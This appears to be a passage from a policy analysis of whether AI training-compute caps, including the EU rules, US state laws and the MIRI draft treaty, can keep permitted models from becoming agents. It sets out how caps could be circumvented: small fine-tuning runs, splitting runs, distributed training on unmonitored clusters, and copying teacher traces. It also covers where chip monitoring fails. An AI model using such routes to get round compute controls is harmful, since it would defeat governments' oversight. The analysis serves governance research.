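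The table shows how much more training Qwen2.5-32B could receive before reaching each limit. For rules that count cumulative compute, the figure is the limit minus the compute already used in pretraining.

| Rule or proposal | Consequence of exceeding it | Further training allowed, in FLOP | Multiple of s1's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, one-third rule | Modifier becomes a provider | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 120,000 |
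| EU, original compute unknown | Modifier becomes a provider | 3.3 × 10²² | 3,300 |
| EU, 10²⁵ total | Presumption of systemic risk | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 650,000 |
| California and New York | Reporting duties | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 million |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% rule | Fine-tuning counts towards the total | 5.3 × 10²³ | 53,000 |
| MIRI draft treaty | Prohibition | 10²³ | 10,000 |
| Aguirre's cap | Prohibition | 10²⁷ | 100 million |

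SWE-Master's supervised fine-tuning turned a weak software agent into a fairly capable one using at most 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. This training would also fall below every limit in the table, by a factor of seven or more.

### A lower threshold for models trained to reason

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, approaches the problem from the compute a model uses after training. In his rough rule, multiplying the compute spent on each answer by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pretraining compute by five:

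$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}$$

Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that, on one estimate, a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much compute per answer. A threshold based on training compute alone would miss such a model. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a less favorable tradeoff, in which cutting training compute by three to four orders of magnitude requires five to six orders of magnitude more compute for inference (running the finished model).

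Ord notes that many methods for using more inference stop helping beyond a certain limit, as budget forcing did for s1, although developers keep pushing that limit higher.

Counting inference directly would make the rule depend on how people use a model, which Ord considers a different and harder kind of regulation. He suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models post-trained to benefit from heavy inference.

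s1 would be covered by this rule. Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, and s1's fine-tuning prepared the model to reason at length. The 26-minute run would therefore move the model from the higher threshold to the lower one, because what matters is the purpose of the post-training and not its size. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters would escape even after the same fine-tuning, since pretraining it on 18 trillion tokens takes only about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

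Regulators would need a test for whether post-training had prepared a model to use more inference. Longer traces alone would not be enough to show this, as s1's trial run on truncated examples showed. Ord presents the idea only as a possible way to save compute thresholds and warns that it would make them more complex and leave "fewer bright lines".

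## Whether a compute cap can keep a permitted model from becoming an agent

Every limit in force or under discussion leaves room for fine-tuning runs thousands of times larger than s1's. That alone does not show that a compute cap would fail to prevent agents. A permitted model might lack the abilities an agent needs, or bringing them out might take far more training than s1 did. The argument against relying on a cap needs four claims:

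1. A model that someone may legally train under the cap, or that is already public, has the abilities an agent needs.
2. A small amount of data gets the model to use those abilities as an agent.
3. Training on that data takes a negligible part of any cap high enough to leave useful models legal.
4. Developers can get the data without using compute that the cap would catch.

If all four hold, a compute cap limits how capable an agent can be, but it does not stop anyone from turning a permitted model into an agent.

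Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar conclusion about reasoning in *Import AI 397*, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Clark pointed out that 800,000 examples could turn ordinary models into reasoning models, and argued that controlling compute would no longer be enough. s1 reduced the number to a thousand that same week. Hoogland, in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on AI safety, predicted "proliferation by default" and expected hardware restrictions to become much less workable. Both were writing about models that answer questions, so their conclusions apply to agents only if the four claims hold for agents too.

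### Abilities under a cap

Whether a permitted model has the abilities of an agent depends on the level of the cap. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would permit models with almost any of these abilities. IQuest-Q1, whose developers added agent trajectories before post-training began, took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate. A developer could use about 380 times as much compute without exceeding Aguirre's cap.

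A much lower cap might keep permitted models from becoming capable agents. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. This would rule out a new model like Qwen2.5-32B but allow one with 7 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text. Models of that size have been poor agents so far. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of PC Agent-E failed more than 90% of its tasks.

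The cap would not keep agents that weak for long, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model equal to Qwen2.5-32B could be trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP about 14 months after the original. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at sixtyfold the same reduction would take less than four months. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. They are especially worried about methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because these could appear with little warning.

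Regulators could instead keep lowering the cap, but a lower cap is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Satellites reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more, whereas the draft treaty would require monitoring any cluster of more than 16. Epoch AI has used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

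A developer could also spread one training run over many small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a developer could break the draft treaty's limit with less than $2 million of unmonitored hardware. It proposes tracking chips by memory as well as processing power, and combining the register with whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

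### Training an agent under a cap

Even the draft treaty would not restrict fine-tuning that uses little compute. s1's final run used 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. SWE-Master's supervised fine-tuning, at the upper estimate of 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, would take less than nine days on the same cluster. The draft would require inspectors to approve runs above 10²² FLOP, but both runs fall below that level, so neither team would have needed permission.

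The claim about cost could still fail for agents that work reliably on long tasks, if those agents need large-scale reinforcement learning. A task in AgencyBench takes about a million tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, generating and learning from one attempt of that length takes

8 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

About 390,000 such attempts would use up the 10²³ FLOP that the draft allows for post-training. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts. At this length, they would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the draft allows for training a new model but only about 0.1% of what Aguirre's cap allows. So even if agents need this much reinforcement learning, only a cap about as strict as the draft treaty's would prevent it.

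It is unclear whether agents need so much reinforcement learning. SWE-Master gained far more from imitating other models than from the reinforcement learning that followed. But its tasks took around a hundred steps, so the result is weak evidence about projects that last for weeks. The models it imitated had probably also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and SWE-Master could benefit from that without repeating it.

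Some models, such as the open MiniMax M2.5, need only a simple tool loop to become agents. This involves no further training, so there is no training run for a cap to limit. The claims about data and training cost therefore hardly matter for strong models that are already public.

### Supplying the examples

Nearly all the successful small-data projects used stronger models as teachers. If developers could train such teachers only by exceeding the cap, the cap might prevent the training examples from being created. One person replying to Hoogland makes this point, arguing that generating good data is hard, while retraining other models on it takes little compute. The same person estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain 1 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a typical pretraining set.

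This objection was stronger before 2025. Anyone can now download R1 or either of SWE-Master's teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. A teacher that uses 32 billion parameters per token needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 46 H100-hours, to write a thousand trajectories of a million tokens each. The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so writing the examples would probably not count towards its limits. Often nobody has to run a teacher, because anyone can copy existing examples. s1's thousand examples make a text file of roughly 20 megabytes.

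A permitted model might also improve by attempting many tasks that a program can check and training on its successful attempts. Most of the compute would go into making the attempts, and the draft treaty does not clearly count that as training if it happens separately.

Ord describes a more ambitious version, in which a model uses a lot of inference to find better answers, a new model learns to give those answers directly, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It started with no knowledge of the game and, after 4.9 million games against itself, was far stronger than the best human players. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the method would work for language models. Much of an agent's work also produces no result as clear as a win or loss for a model to learn from.

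### If governments imposed a cap today

Even if governments adopted the draft treaty tomorrow and enforced it perfectly, someone could still build an agent by downloading an open model and connecting it to tools. Barnett puts the weights (the stored parameters) of the largest open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so a model of that size would just fit on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. A user who wanted a better agent could fine-tune a smaller model on a few hundred public trajectories.

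All four claims hold in this case, at least for agents about as capable as those the best open models can support. Companies could also keep running their existing closed models as agents, because the treaty allows continued use of current AI.

The cap would mainly affect later models. Developers could no longer train much larger base models, and better teacher models would arrive more slowly or not at all. Existing agents would still improve through better harnesses and more inference. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models covers data curation, data generation and post-training, but not prompting or anything else that leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

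### If they had imposed it before the first reasoning model

Suppose the same treaty had taken effect in May 2024, four months before OpenAI announced o1. A developer would have had no long reasoning traces to copy, and would have had to produce the first reasoning model by some other method, most likely reinforcement learning.

The treaty's limit on post-training might not have prevented that. Judging by its GPU-hours, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used at most 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but counting tokens gives a much lower estimate. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so if the 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, they took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of what the treaty allows for post-training. Inspectors would still have had to approve the run, and could have refused if the method was not on the treaty's list of permitted techniques. The same number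 of attempts at half the length, with a 32-billion-parameter model, would take 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP and need no approval.

The starting models would have been a bigger obstacle. The treaty would have prohibited training both Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, leaving developers with earlier models. Even after fine-tuning on LIMO's examples, the earlier Qwen1.5-32B did far worse than Qwen2.5. A developer might have been able to prepare an older model by training it further on text that shows checking and backtracking, which helped Llama learn a number puzzle, but nobody knows how much that would have helped on harder problems.

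People could also have written the examples. The traces in s1's dataset average 4,700 tokens, or perhaps 3,500 words. If five people each wrote one trace a day, they could write a thousand in 200 working days. Such traces might be less effective for training than a model's, since training on human demonstrations alone improved PC Agent-E only a little.

A cap in May 2024 would therefore probably have delayed capable agents, mainly by preventing better base models. But if one group had succeeded and published its model, much of the delay could have ended for everyone else, since copying the model's reasoning would take only a few GPU-hours. Clark called DeepSeek's release of R1 a "one-way ratchet" for this reason.

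### What a cap still does

Many defenders of a cap could accept all of this, because they are not trying to prevent every agent. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An agent that repairs software or books travel may be tolerable by that standard.

A cap on pretraining also limits what later training can bring out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, calls total training compute a key determinant of a model's capabilities. The small-data results support this, since a large Qwen model reasoned far better than a small one after both were trained on LIMO's examples. Pistillo and Villalobos also report a general view that fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on narrow tasks but usually adds little to general capabilities.

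The argument is a stronger objection to proposals that would keep highly capable tools legal while restricting agents, such as Aguirre's. With a cap as high as his, he would have to rely mainly on the strict liability he also proposes to discourage agents.

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and no one can train a dangerous model below the threshold. He lists four developments that could undermine these conditions: distributed training, more efficient algorithms, new approaches such as inference scaling, and the failure of restrictions on research.

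He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm, could substantially help to build a system that would, or could do either after modification. Under this definition, a model that only answers questions can be too dangerous to permit if fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples would turn it into a dangerous agent. Regulators would have to base the cap on what people could make from a permitted model, including with better tools and longer inference.

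A compute cap could need a large safety margin to keep a permitted model from becoming an agent. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a cap meant to keep systems below the level of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would have to be around 10²⁴ FLOP, and lower still to allow for any gain from fine-tuning or a better harness. Nobody can work out the right margin in advance because, as Barnett notes, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. He recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clear warning.

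A cap set too high would be hard to correct. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to monitor its use, which is much harder than monitoring training. He rates both developing and releasing such a model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Even if a developer deleted its model, it could not prove to other countries that no copies remained.

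### Alternatives to a training cap

Governments could limit post-training separately, restrict access to model weights, hide the outputs of strong teacher models, or regulate how people run agents. The table shows which ways of making an agent each measure would prevent.

| Measure | Fine-tuning on a thousand examples | Millions of long reinforcement learning attempts | A tool loop without training |
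|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| Keeping weights private | Only for unreleased models | Only for unreleased models | No, if customers can use the model online |
| Hiding teachers' reasoning | Partly | No | No |
| Rules on running agents | If regulators can detect the agent | If regulators can detect the agent | If regulators can detect the agent |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether compute thresholds should count post-training and running models. A separate limit on post-training avoids that dispute and directly targets large-scale reinforcement learning. The draft treaty counts any further training of models that existed before it as post-training, so a developer could not escape the lower post-training limit by calling the work continued pretraining. But the wording appears to apply to each run, which might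 allow a developer to divide a large training programme into several smaller runs.

The limit would have to fall to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or seven hours on one H100, to cover s1. A limit that low would also cover much harmless fine-tuning, and regulators would struggle to detect violations. Ansari cites software that was 95% accurate at identifying AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a customer splits training between cloud providers.

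Keeping weights private would stop outsiders from fine-tuning a model themselves, however little compute that took. It would not restrict the developer, recover models that are already public, or prevent customers from connecting a model to tools through an online service. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a legal category for derivatives of covered models, including copies fine-tuned with less compute than the bill's threshold. Such a category could keep a model subject to the law after someone modified it with little compute, but regulators would still have to find out who had modified it.

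Ord gives a reason to worry less about public weights. If the best results depend on a lot of inference, whoever downloads a model still has to pay for that inference. The expense may keep people from running large numbers of agents, but probably not from running one agent for an important task.

Clark argued that governments trying to control AI would also have to control the services that provide access to reasoning models, to keep reasoning traces from leaking. Like hiding o1's reasoning, this would protect the traces of new closed models but not those of R1 or other open models.

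Hiding a closed agent's reasoning is also only partial protection, because customers may still see its commands and their results. Someone could have another model reconstruct the missing reasoning, as Claude did for PC Agent-E's human recordings. The PC Agent-E project did not measure how much the reconstructed reasoning helped on its own, so it is unclear how well this would work.

Of these measures, only deployment rules could cover an agent made without further training. They could, for example, require a licence to run certain agents or forbid agents from carrying out particular transactions without human approval. Such rules would apply to what the agent does, regardless of the compute used to make it.

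For dangerous models, Barnett suggests monitoring chips, either to detect prohibited work or to verify that they run only approved models. A list of approved models would not distinguish tools from agents, because the same weights can serve as either. To tell them apart, regulators would have to examine what the model was connected to and what it was doing, which would be far more intrusive than counting training compute.

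Deployment rules would be easier to enforce against large operators. Another reply to Hoogland argues that hardware will still matter even if everyone has the best models, because some people will be able to run them much more than others. A company running agents for thousands of customers needs many chips and has a business that regulators can inspect. Regulators would find it much harder to locate someone running a single agent on a private server.
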